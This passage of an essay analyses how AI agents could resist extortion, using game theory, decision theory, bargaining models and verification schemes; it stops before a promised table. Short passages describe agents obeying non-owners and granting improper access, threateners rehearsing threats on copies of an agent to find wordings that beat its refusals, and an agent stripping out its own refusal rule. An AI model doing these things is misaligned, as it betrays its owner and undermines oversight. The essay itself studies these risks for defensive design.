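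Suppose that the target suffers the harm with probability $p$ if it refuses and with probability $q$ even if it pays. It loses $30p$ on average by refusing and $10 + 30q$ by paying, so it pays only if

$$p - q > \frac{10}{30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A threatener who carries out 60% of his threats and never harms anyone who pays will collect. One who carries out every threat but also harms 70% of those who pay will get nothing, although his threats are more credible, because paying him gives less protection. Later demands also reduce the benefit of paying. If paying 10 today leads to two more demands of 10, a target who keeps paying loses 30 in total, as much as by refusing.

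A leader who seems mad about everything is in this position. Seitz and Talmadge argue that he even becomes predictable, because his opponents expect more demands whatever they do. They may then decide to fight before he grows stronger. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, hitting a compound where Qaddafi lived, and overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. A British intelligence assessment from 2002 called Saddam a rational actor, but one who took risks and always wanted more power. McManus argues that the Bush administration held a similar view and concluded that it couldn't deter him. In both cases, the United States was strong enough to attack if it preferred to, but few opponents of a supposed madman are that strong.

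Donald Trump's dealings with Iran have revived the debate. Latham (2026) observed in January that people in the White House and elsewhere seemed to regard unpredictability as an asset. James Boys, who has written a book on the madman theory, gives a partly favourable account of it in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026). He credits the approach with new trade deals and higher NATO spending in Trump's first term. He also argues that Trump's threats are hard to dismiss because Trump has carried some out, including the threat to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities.

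On the less favourable reading, bombing Iran made Trump's threats more credible but did nothing to make his promises credible. Boys himself describes repeated claims of imminent peace followed by more fighting, and if Iran's leaders expect this to continue, they have little to gain from concessions. He adds that an opponent who believes a threat may strike first, and that one who thinks a leader is mad has no reason to trust negotiations with him. Seitz and Talmadge had already judged that Trump's first-term attempts to use the madman strategy on Iran and North Korea had failed. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because American military power would frighten Iran even if Trump seemed sane.

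A target of extortion has an assurance problem too, because it needs others to think that leaving it alone is safe. Suppose that an AI agent sometimes attacks without provocation and that each attack costs a neighbour 30. If the neighbour can disable the agent for 5, this is worth doing once the chance of an attack is above one in six. A supplier who earns 4 on an order but would lose 50 from an outburst should simply stop dealing with the agent once the chance of an outburst exceeds 8%. How reliably the agent refuses threats doesn't affect either decision.

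Formal models give similar results. In Acharya and Grillo's *War with Crazy Types* (2014), peace is the only outcome if everybody knows that both leaders are rational, but war is possible if one of them might be crazy.

An agent that only refuses avoids most of this, because it doesn't harm anyone who leaves it alone. An agent that also retaliates is riskier to threaten, but bystanders have reason to worry that it will retaliate against them by mistake. The leaders whom reporters called mad were mostly known for being dangerous, not for quietly refusing demands. McManus's finding that others challenged them more often is therefore a stronger argument against building an agent with a violent temper than against building one that only refuses.

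### Costs at home

Seeming mad can also alarm a leader's own side. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significantly hurt them at home, which could cancel some of the benefit. Schwartz regards this as clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found. However, survey experiments only measure how people respond to an imagined crisis, and a government deciding whether to give in would have far more at stake.

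Nixon's alert shows how fear of a backlash can weaken a threat. He kept the alert secret because he expected the public and America's allies to disapprove, and the secrecy made the alert hard for the Soviets to understand. Allies can also restrain a leader openly. In 1950, after Harry Truman said publicly that he hadn't ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington uninvited. Truman eventually promised not to use them without first consulting the British.

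An AI agent's owner can restrain it in much the same way, by stepping in to pay the extorter. Extortion can therefore still work against an agent that would never give in, if its owner is willing to pay.

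## Refusing by reasoning: policies chosen before the threat

Threat-ignorers, angry people and supposed madmen all refuse because something stops them from taking the best option left once they have been threatened. Some decision theorists think an agent can refuse without such an obstacle. In their view, a target that gives in to a committed threatener has stopped reasoning too soon, and would refuse if it also considered why the threat was made.

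This approach could also protect an agent from the last extortionist in a series. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a calculating target's only reason to refuse is to maintain a reputation that deters later extortionists, so it pays the last one. An agent that refuses because of what extortionists predict about it has as much reason to refuse the last one as the first, provided the last one can predict its response.

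### How a decision can keep a threat away

Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers, tells an agent to choose the act with the best consequences. An agent that follows it therefore reasons case by case and pays a threatener who is committed to carrying out the threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes instead that the agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best, counting everything that depends on that function.

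They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. Similarly, an accurate predictor has to work through some version of the agent's decision. So when the agent imagines deciding differently, it should imagine that the prediction was different too.

Their main example of extortion involves a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the target sends her 1,000 dollars within a day. Publication would cost each of them a million dollars. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

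A causal agent pays, because losing 1,000 is better than losing a million. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. A functional agent reasons that she will predict whatever its decision function outputs. If the output is "pay", it will lose 1,000, and if the output is "refuse", she will leave it alone. So it refuses without having to bind itself beforehand, whereas a causal agent would have paid for a way to do so.

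The functional agent refuses only when refusers lose less on average than payers. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses 900 on average and a payer loses 1,000, so the agent refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. Once the error rate exceeds 0.1%, the agent pays. As with fixed refusal, that limit is the demand divided by the harm.

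Updateless decision theory reaches the same result by choosing a policy, a rule that covers every situation the agent might face. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs the agent held before it learned which situation it was in. Despite the theory's name, the agent still uses new information, in whatever way it would have wanted to beforehand. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected that an agent judging by its old beliefs would keep choosing avocado sandwiches after finding out that it preferred hummus. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski replied that the best policy, even by the old beliefs, is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. The agent would have wanted beforehand to act on its own tastes, but not to pay whenever someone threatened it.

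### The threat is already here

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the theory's advice to refuse blackmailers insane. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you are certain nothing like this will happen to you again. An agent that follows the theory still refuses, because those who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

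MacAskill's version of the objection is more extreme. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to choose the right one. She would have left the bomb out if she had expected the person to choose the left box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory says to take the left box, even with the bomb in it. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring to choose the best one.

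Demski answered that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it. Before the prediction, someone who will take the left box can expect to save 100 dollars and runs a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, far smaller than the risks people accept every day. Taking the left box is a good bet that has turned out terribly. In the coconut case, Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether an agent should stick to such a bet after losing it.

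Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents using functional decision theory end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on whether you compare agents that have already received a threat or agents over their whole lifetimes. Even over a lifetime, refusers do better only in some environments, since someone might punish agents for using the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the outcome depends on how an agent decides, not only on what it does. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

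Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a designer, as was true of the one between Parfit and Gauthier. MacAskill reaches a view like Parfit's by applying causal decision theory to agents as well as to acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) instead recommends committing now to do whatever one would later wish to have committed to, and leaves open whether the resulting acts are rational. Unlike a list of useful dispositions, such a general commitment also covers kinds of threat that nobody thought of when writing the list.

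A harder problem for the designer is that the argument works only against threateners whose predictions depend on the agent's own reasoning. MacAskill points out that a predictor rarely needs anything like a copy of someone's reasoning. If Scots tended to choose one way and the English another, knowing where a person came from would be enough. Similarly, a ransomware gang might know only that hospitals often pay. A particular hospital's reasoning would then have almost no effect on the gang's estimate, so a functional agent running the hospital's accounts would have little reason to refuse.

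The theory also requires an agent to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which is like imagining that 2 + 2 equals 5. Schwarz says that nobody has a good account of how to reason from such an impossibility, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still raises this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares list the problem as open. A designer can avoid the problem by estimating how many threats each policy would attract, but an agent reasoning for itself must decide which threateners are predicting it and which would have acted the same way regardless.

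### Refusing only some of the time

An agent that chooses a policy can refuse at random, just often enough to make threats unprofitable, rather than always refusing or always paying.

The ultimatum game for 10 shows how this works. A responder who thinks an even split is fair could reject every offer below 5. That removes any reason to offer less, but it leaves her with nothing if someone offers 4 anyway. She does better by accepting 4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps 6 if she accepts, so he expects slightly less than 5, which he could have had by offering an even split. She can treat lower offers in the same way:

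| Offer | Proposer keeps if she accepts | She accepts with probability just under | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.6 |

The general rule needs three numbers. Let $F$ be what the other party would get by behaving acceptably, $x$ what it gets if the agent accepts its demand, and $y$ what it gets if the agent refuses. The agent should accept with a probability just under

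$$q = \frac{F - y}{x - y}$$

In the ultimatum game, $F$ is 5, $x$ is 6 and $y$ is 0, which gives 5/6. In the running example, behaving acceptably means making no threat, so $F$ is 0. The threatener gains 9 if the target pays and loses 6 if it refuses, which gives 6/15, or 0.4. The target should therefore refuse slightly more often than the refusal threshold of 60%.

A stray threat then costs

$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 10 = 22$$

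on average, compared with 30 under fixed refusal. Refusing at random is better than always paying if up to 45% of threats come anyway, while fixed refusal is better only up to 33%. With a harm of 300, the limits are about 1 in 18 and 1 in 30. So the agent gains something, but a rare threat of disaster is still very dangerous. Its owner can reduce that danger by making the harm itself smaller, as Oesterheld and colleagues try to do with surrogate goals, which give threateners something harmless to threaten instead.

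The saving is much larger when the threatener would suffer badly from its own threat. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who meets someone with no steering wheel loses 10 by swerving and 100 by driving on. If she swerves just under 91% of the time, the other driver expects a small loss from throwing out his wheel. She loses about 18 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by never swerving.

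Like the refusal threshold, the rule doesn't depend on the size of the harm to the target, but it does require the agent to refuse larger demands more often. The agent has to refuse a demand of 5 just over 40% of the time and a demand of 20 just over 76% of the time, or threateners will choose whichever demand it refuses too rarely.

### What the agent has to know

To set these probabilities, the agent needs to know how much the threatener gains from the concession, how much it spends on making the threat, and how much it loses by carrying it out. Refusing too rarely is much worse than refusing too often. Suppose the agent refuses 60% of the time because it thinks the threatener would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, but the true figure is 0. The agent would have to refuse 90% of the time to deter threats, so every threat is profitable. The agent loses 22 to each one, more than twice what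 it would lose by always giving in. If it refuses 90% of the time when 60% would have been enough, it still deters the threats, but loses 28 instead of 22 to each one that is made anyway. An agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should therefore always refuse.

Threateners also have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out their threats. If a threatener convinces the agent that this loss would be 50, the agent will refuse only about 15% of the time. If the true loss is 5, the threatener makes an average profit of almost 7.

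Even with good information, an agent that refuses just often enough leaves no margin for error. The table shows what it would cost to add one:

| Chance of refusal | Threatener's average result | Target's average loss to a stray threat of 30 | To a stray threat of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | −0.15 | 22 | 187 |
| 70% | −1.5 | 24 | 213 |
| 80% | −3 | 26 | 242 |
| 100% | −6 | 30 | 300 |

A threatener who enjoys the publicity or slightly overestimates its chances will go ahead at 61%, but would need a much stronger motive at 80%. When the harm is 30, the extra safety requires little sacrifice.

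The agent also has to draw random numbers that nobody can predict. Computers usually imitate randomness with a fixed calculation, and Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, notes that a sufficiently powerful observer could predict the result. A threatener who could do this would make threats only in the 40% of cases where the agent was going to pay.

The agent also should not make a new random draw each time someone repeats a demand. If it has a 40% chance of paying each time, a gang that asks a second time before carrying out its threat will collect 64% of the time. The ultimatum game has a similar problem. Suppose a responder accepts an offer of 1 out of 10 with a probability just under 5/9, and accepts a fair offer of 5 if she rejected the first. The proposer then averages about 7.2, so he does better by starting with 1 than by offering 5 immediately. A responder who refuses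 all second offers avoids this, but she also loses deals when the other side has an honest reason to improve its offer, such as learning that the goods are worth more than it thought.

### Where hard bargaining ends

The rule for refusing at random depends on $F$, and there is no agreed way to set $F$. Defining extortion as whatever a good policy refuses doesn't help, because the agent would already need to know the good policy to recognise extortion.

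Policy reasoning can handle some cases without a definition of extortion. Suppose that a tenant owes 10 in rent and would lose 30 if her landlord evicted her. Her payoffs look the same as in extortion. But evicting her costs the landlord 5, and he can then let the flat to someone else for 10. He would evict her for not paying whatever he had predicted about her, so a policy of refusing wouldn't prevent the eviction, and she should pay. The landlord is giving a warning in Schelling's sense. The agent can tell by asking whether the other side would still go ahead if it had expected a refusal from the start.

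Suppose the landlord knows how much she would hate to move and raises the rent to 25, although a new tenant would still pay only 10. He gets 25 if she accepts and 5 if she leaves. Under the rule, she should accept with a probability just under 25% if she thinks 10 is the proper rent, or just under 75% if she thinks improvements to the flat justify 20. To apply the rule, she must first decide what he deserves, which was the disputed question.

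The rule is still useful in clear cases of extortion, where the threatener has no claim to anything and $F$ is 0. The difficulty is greatest in ordinary commerce, where agents will do most of their business. An agent that sets $F$ too low will reject fair prices and may look like a blackmailer itself.

### When both sides think they are being fair

Two honest agents can both follow the rule and still hurt each other. If a proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6 out of $10 and the responder believes in an even split, they lose the deal about 17% of the time. If he believes he deserves $8, they lose it about 37% of the time. Those losses may be tolerable when dividing $10, but not when rejecting an offer means war.

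Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests a way to limit such losses without relying on chance. In his example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma four times, getting 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One insists on defecting once while the other always cooperates, which would give him 14 and her 9. If she accepts, everyone learns that insisting works. But she can safely accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11. He then gets more than the 8 he would get without a deal but less than the 12 he would get if both always cooperated, so he gains nothing from a self-serving idea of fairness.

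Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides end up worse off than under a fair one. The agents lose more as their ideas of fairness move apart, until they are back at 8 each. He assumes each agent already has a way to work out what is fair, but doesn't say what it is.

He also warns that an agent must account for the other side's alternatives. If a proposer offers 4 out of 10, keeping 6, and could earn 3 elsewhere after a rejection, accepting with a probability of 5/6 no longer deters him. The responder has to lower that probability below 2/3. The same adjustment applies when a threatener could sell stolen files to other buyers.

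How much conflict remains depends on how much agents' ideas of fairness differ. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to settle on similar enough ways of bargaining. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overstated. Safe Pareto improvements might help, since they don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

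### A policy is only as good as the beliefs behind it

An updateless agent chooses its policy from the beliefs it held at some earlier time. If those beliefs were badly wrong, the policy can be too. Suppose an agent starts out convinced that only 5% of threats would still come if it always refused, so it adopts that policy. If the true figure is 50%, it loses 15 for every threat that a payer would have received, while a payer would lose 10.

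The natural reply is that a sensible policy would allow for this. The agent could decide in advance to refuse at first, count the threats, and start paying if more than a third of the expected number come anyway. Because it chose this rule beforehand, it could learn from experience without giving up the benefits of having a policy.

But threateners can exploit whatever the policy responds to. Suppose ten refused threats convince the agent that refusal doesn't work. A threatener can deliberately make ten losing threats, losing 60 in total, and then collect 9 from each later threat, so it profits from the seventh payment onwards. The agent could protect itself by ignoring the number of threats, but then it would never find out if its first estimate was wrong.

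The agent must choose whether its policy should depend on each piece of information. Using a fact helps the agent respond to the world as it is, but may also give somebody a way to manipulate it. No rule can identify which facts are safe to use without relying on beliefs about who the agent might face, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the agent studies all the facts before deciding which to use, they have already influenced it.

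The choice may be easier in practice than in theory. An agent can safely learn the price of steel or the cost of restoring its files, because nobody is likely to have arranged those facts to extract money from it. It should be more careful with facts that a threatener controls, such as how many threats it has received lately. Developers can also do much of the learning before they deploy an agent, although they currently know very little about how advanced AI systems will bargain with one another.

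### The threatener can reason about policies too

Everything that recommends refusal to the target has a counterpart for the threatener. The target reasons that if it is going to refuse, the best response is to leave it alone. The threatener reasons that if it is going to carry out its threats regardless, the best response is to pay. Each compares its options by supposing that the other side will adapt:

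| Policy | Other side's best response | Result for the one choosing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | Threaten | −10 |
| Target refuses | Make no threat | 0 |
| Threatener never threatens | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Threatener always threatens and follows through | Pay | +9 |

The target chooses to refuse and the threatener chooses to threaten, so the target loses 30 and the threatener loses 6. Gibbard criticised this reasoning in a reply to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who also rejected it. It means "acting as if you were choosing first, when in fact you aren't", and when both drivers in Chicken do this, they crash.

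Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their agent expects an opponent to adapt to it only if the opponent really does predict it. Their blackmailer does, because she looks at what the target will do before deciding whether to run her program. A blackmailer who ran it regardless would not be adapting to the target. But she could have made herself that way because she expected it to work, and then the target has to decide whether her stubbornness is itself a response to how targets reason.

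Better prediction doesn't determine which side goes first. Gibbard describes two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian children's game in which one player tries to jump on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Even if each robot can read the other's program, they can't both predict each other in time, because both would then succeed, and the feet would have to match and not match. At least one robot has to act without knowing what the other will do. Acting without that knowledge may be the stronger position in extortion, as in a commitment race. DiGiovanni argues that updateless reasoning still leaves agents with an incentive to make their decisions depend less on one another.

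*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions work by Vojtěch Kovařík and others on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead agents to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

Some things favour the target, since many potential victims share an interest in being known to refuse, and a threatener who meets only refusers loses 6 each time. But in a single clash, the target can save 20 by giving way and the threatener can save only 6, so the target is under more pressure to back down. Random refusal reduces the target's average loss in a clash from 30 to 22, but it also reduces the threatener's average loss from 6 to almost nothing, which gives a stubborn threatener less reason to change.

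### When reasoned and built-in refusal look the same

A threatener who can predict that an agent will always refuse will leave it alone, whether the agent refuses because it has reasoned about policies or because its developer gave it a disposition to refuse. Schwarz adds that an agent that follows causal decision theory would also rarely be blackmailed if it had enough pride or a vengeful streak. He says that when designing an agent, he would rather adjust what it cares about than change its decision theory.

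The two agents differ when circumstances change. If the threatened harm rises from 30 to 3,000 and one threat in 50 would be made whatever the agent's policy, the reasoning agent calculates that it would now lose 60 by always refusing for every 10 it would lose by paying, and changes its policy. The other keeps refusing until its developer intervenes. The reasoning agent can also recognise extortion that nobody described to it, such as a threat disguised as an automatic process, and it needs no special exception to pay rent.

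A causal agent with a built-in rule against paying will agree with Parfit that paying is better, so it has a reason to remove the rule if it ever gains the power to change its own code or hand the decision to another system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a functional agent would not want to abandon its refusal, because it expects that an agent that looked for a way out would attract more blackmail.

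However, a threatener can argue with the reasoning agent, which gives in if it believes the threat would have come whatever its policy was. So a threatener can claim to be a fanatic, to have misread the agent's policy, or to have set off an automatic process by accident, and can produce evidence for this. If the agent believes the story, it will give in for what seems to it a good reason, and other threateners will learn which story to tell. An agent that always refuses doesn't consider the story. It is also easier to check, since an outsider only has to confirm that it refuses, without working out which arguments might change its mind.

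## Building refusal into an AI agent and letting others verify it

Someone who wants to resist extortion can let a representative do the bargaining. In his 1956 essay, Schelling described two ways this can help. The representative may have instructions that nobody can change in time, as when American negotiators have to stay within a law and everyone knows Congress won't meet soon enough to amend it. Or the representative may have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

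The first method fails if the other side can find whoever is able to release the representative. Schelling imagines a man who would pay 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than 16,000, with 5,000 to forfeit if he does, and shows the seller the contract. The seller can then negotiate with the third party instead, offering a small sum to cancel the bet and pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for 16,000 and the third party will get nothing.

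An AI agent's owner is often the third party who could pay in its place. If threats are worth making only when the chance of refusal is below 60%, even an agent that always refuses won't deter threateners who expect its owner to step in and pay more than 40% of the time.

### Who can undo the refusal

The easiest way to make an agent refuse is to put an instruction in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts work. The owner can delete the instruction in seconds, so a threatener who knows the owner's identity will write to the owner instead. Other people may be able to override the instruction too. In the eleven case studies of *Agents of Chaos*, AI agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave them access they should not have had.

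Training puts the disposition to refuse in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An owner who rents the model from a developer usually can't change the weights, but can switch to a different model. If the weights are available for download, the owner can also retrain the model. The developer is harder to pressure than a single owner, since weakening the model for one customer would make every other customer's agent look weaker. But the developer doesn't lose the 30 when an agent refuses, so it may keep the disposition even when it would make sense for the owner to pay.

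Ordinary software around the model can also enforce a refusal. A filter could delete threats before the model reads them, but it would have to recognise every way of wording one. It is simpler to check what the agent is about to do and block any payment to a stranger, though whoever maintains the software can remove that check.

The limits on an agent's authority described earlier are harder to undo if they are enforced outside its software, for example by a bank that requires a second signature. Persuading or retraining the agent then does not remove them. Schelling mentions trucks with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", so robbers can see that threatening the driver would be pointless, although the trucking company presumably still has a key.

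An owner can make any of these arrangements harder to reverse by requiring several people to agree to the change. Schelling noted that a buyer who had made his bet with many people would be harder to release, because the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation. A delay can also help, but only when the threatener can't wait. If changes to the agent take three days, a threatener can otherwise set a deadline of four. Both measures also slow the owner down when the agent has mistaken an ordinary supplier for an extortionist.

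### What a threatener can learn from a copy

A threatener may be able to copy an AI agent and rehearse a threat on the copy, which is impossible with a human opponent. Someone who has the same model and the same instructions can send the threat to a copy a thousand times and count the refusals. Someone who can only rent the underlying model learns less, because the owner's instructions and software also affect the response.

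*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of 100,000 dollars. If the assistant is honest, she and the company share a profit of 50,000. If the company has told it to steal, the company gets the whole 150,000. Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and keeps her money in the bank. If she can test the assistant for 7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times in six, the company cheats only 7% of the time, and both are better off on average.

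If somebody subsidises the tests so that Alice always runs one, the company is in effect committing itself first. This helps a target that always refuses, as long as the threatener hasn't committed itself before testing. Kovařík and colleagues don't consider a threatener who has already committed, because they assume that the player who runs the test always responds in its own best interest.

Testing also leaves agents willing to pay without the protection of being mistaken for refusers. Without tests, threats stop once more than 60% of agents are refusers, as with hidden anger. If a test costs 0.5, a threatener can identify the payers and gain 9 from each, which is profitable until about 94% of agents are refusers. Refusers benefit because nobody threatens them by mistake.

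The agent must be unable to tell a test from a real threat. An agent that recognises tests could refuse in all of them and still pay when the threat is real, and threateners who suspected this would ignore the results. This uncertainty can even give an agent that decides case by case a reason to refuse. Refusing saves its owner 10 if the agent is in a test that will decide whether the threatener goes ahead, but loses an extra 20 if the threat is real. The agent should therefore refuse when it thinks the chance of being in such a test is above two thirds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions earlier work on players who don't know whether they are in a simulation.

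A more serious problem for the target is that a threatener can search for the one threat that works. Suppose an agent refuses 999 out of 1,000 differently worded threats. A threatener who has tried all 1,000 on a copy of the agent will send the real agent the one that worked. The agent's average refusal rate then matters much less than its refusal rate for the most effective threat anyone can find.

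Experiments with the board game Go suggest that such weaknesses are hard to remove. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, regularly lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's developers then trained it against this kind of attack, until the attacker won none of 50 games against one version. With more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching more deeply before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

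A threatener may not need a copy of the agent it wants to extort. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small model trained as a buyer earned an average reward of 0.41 against GPT-5.4, a much stronger seller it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 when it played the buyer. The test only involved haggling over prices, so it shows that bargaining skill can carry over from one opponent to another, but threats may be different.

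Refusing extortion should be easier to secure than playing Go, because the owner can have simple software handle part of the refusal. For example, if the agent's bank blocks payments to strangers, an extorter can't get money out of the agent however they word the threat. An attacker's search for weak points is most dangerous when the refusal depends entirely on the model's judgement.

Inspection can also reveal weaknesses unrelated to refusal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. One has a strong army, and its rival would accept a peaceful settlement if inspectors could confirm this. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is the strong country's weak point. The rival won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess, but it will once it knows. The strong country may therefore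 keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that inspection could have prevented.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let each side's program reveal private information only if it can verify that the other side's program will reveal its own and keep to the agreement. They say current systems can't do this. For now, an owner could let an auditor examine the agent and publish only how often it refused, but then threateners have to trust the auditor.

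### Programs that read each other

An agent's policy is easier to verify if it is a readable program. The standard example, from Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, uses the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", neither player can gain by changing programs, because the other program would then defect.

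A target could use the same idea to publish a program that trades with anyone but refuses all threats, and a threatener's program could read it and hold back. But being able to read each other's programs doesn't guarantee this outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, since the players can submit programs that ignore each other. So there can still be an equilibrium in which the threatener always threatens and the target always pays.

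Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. Programs that analyse each other's behaviour would avoid this, but they have been hard to write. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

Language models have made it easier to read an agent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that used randomness, which is a problem for verifying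 an agent that refuses only some of the time. The test also used explicit code, and a disposition that exists only in a model's weights is much harder to inspect.

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in plain English. One player could split a sum of money equally or keep it, and a language model read both players' documents to decide which choice that player's document implied. Of nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those who would share with it came first. Always sharing and always keeping the money came last. Writing a clear document also mattered, because a player wrongly judged uncooperative lost about five times as much as a player who shared with someone by mistake.

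In that tournament, the language model applied every document as written, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another. Real agents can do that, so unless something forces an agent to follow its stated policy, a threatener learns little from its public claim that it never gives in to threats.

### Contracts that help the extortionist

Smart contracts can make a refusal binding, but they can do the same for a threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and another can start a nuclear war. The first player normally keeps the coin, because the threat of war is not credible. But if the second player can first deploy a contract that starts the war unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over.

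A threatener can also commit to punishing a target for binding itself to refuse. New British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letters and has already ordered a strike if they call for retaliation. A letter calling for retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter. Similarly, a gang could commit to attacking any company that installs an agent that refuses ransoms. The gang's contract wouldn't need to analyze the company's software, only to check whether the company had installed one particular version that pays.

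Some systems are immune to this kind of attack. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until delivery, and found that one was immune. In the other, a seller could use a contract to force the buyer to dispute a delivery that had arrived, and so lose a deposit. Checking for immunity is easy with two players who see every move, but very hard in general.

Contracts also help extortionists by making their promises believable. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, studied the extortion of validators, the people who help run the Ethereum blockchain. Each validator deposits 32 units of Ethereum's currency, and the system confiscates at least one unit if their computer appears to cheat. A criminal who steals the key the computer uses for its daily work can't take the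 deposit but can make the computer cheat. Normally the victim would worry that the criminal will take the ransom and then demand more. A contract can remove that worry by automatically releasing the deposit if the victim pays and triggering the penalty otherwise. Bhudia and colleagues conclude that victims would often do best to pay.

Some contracts let an extortionist demand money without threatening to damage anything. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025), the extortionist tells one player to pay a fee, or it will reward another player for doing something that hurts the first. For example, it could demand 5 from a shop and promise the shop's competitor a bonus for cutting prices if the shop refuses. An agent trained to recognise threats of violence or sabotage might not flag this, because the extortionist only offers to give somebody money. *Game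 Manipulators* (2023) analyses similar offers and predicts that they will spread more easily on blockchains, where the extortionist doesn't need a notary to hold the promised reward.

An owner who publishes an agent's code to prove that it refuses threats also risks extortion by attackers who find flaws in the code. *Extorsionware* (2022) describes how an attacker could search a blockchain for flawed contracts, use one to send $1,000 of a company's money to somebody as proof, and demand $1 million for revealing the flaw.

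### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

All these methods are meant to prevent threats, but the owner still loses 30 when someone makes one anyway. A surrogate goal reduces that loss. The owner makes the agent care about something that doesn't matter to the owner, so that a threatener can threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the new goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from the real target.

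In the example from the first section, Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob can make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

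The agent remains as willing to give in as before, and only the loss from refusal disappears. In the running example, the owner's average loss per threat changes as follows:

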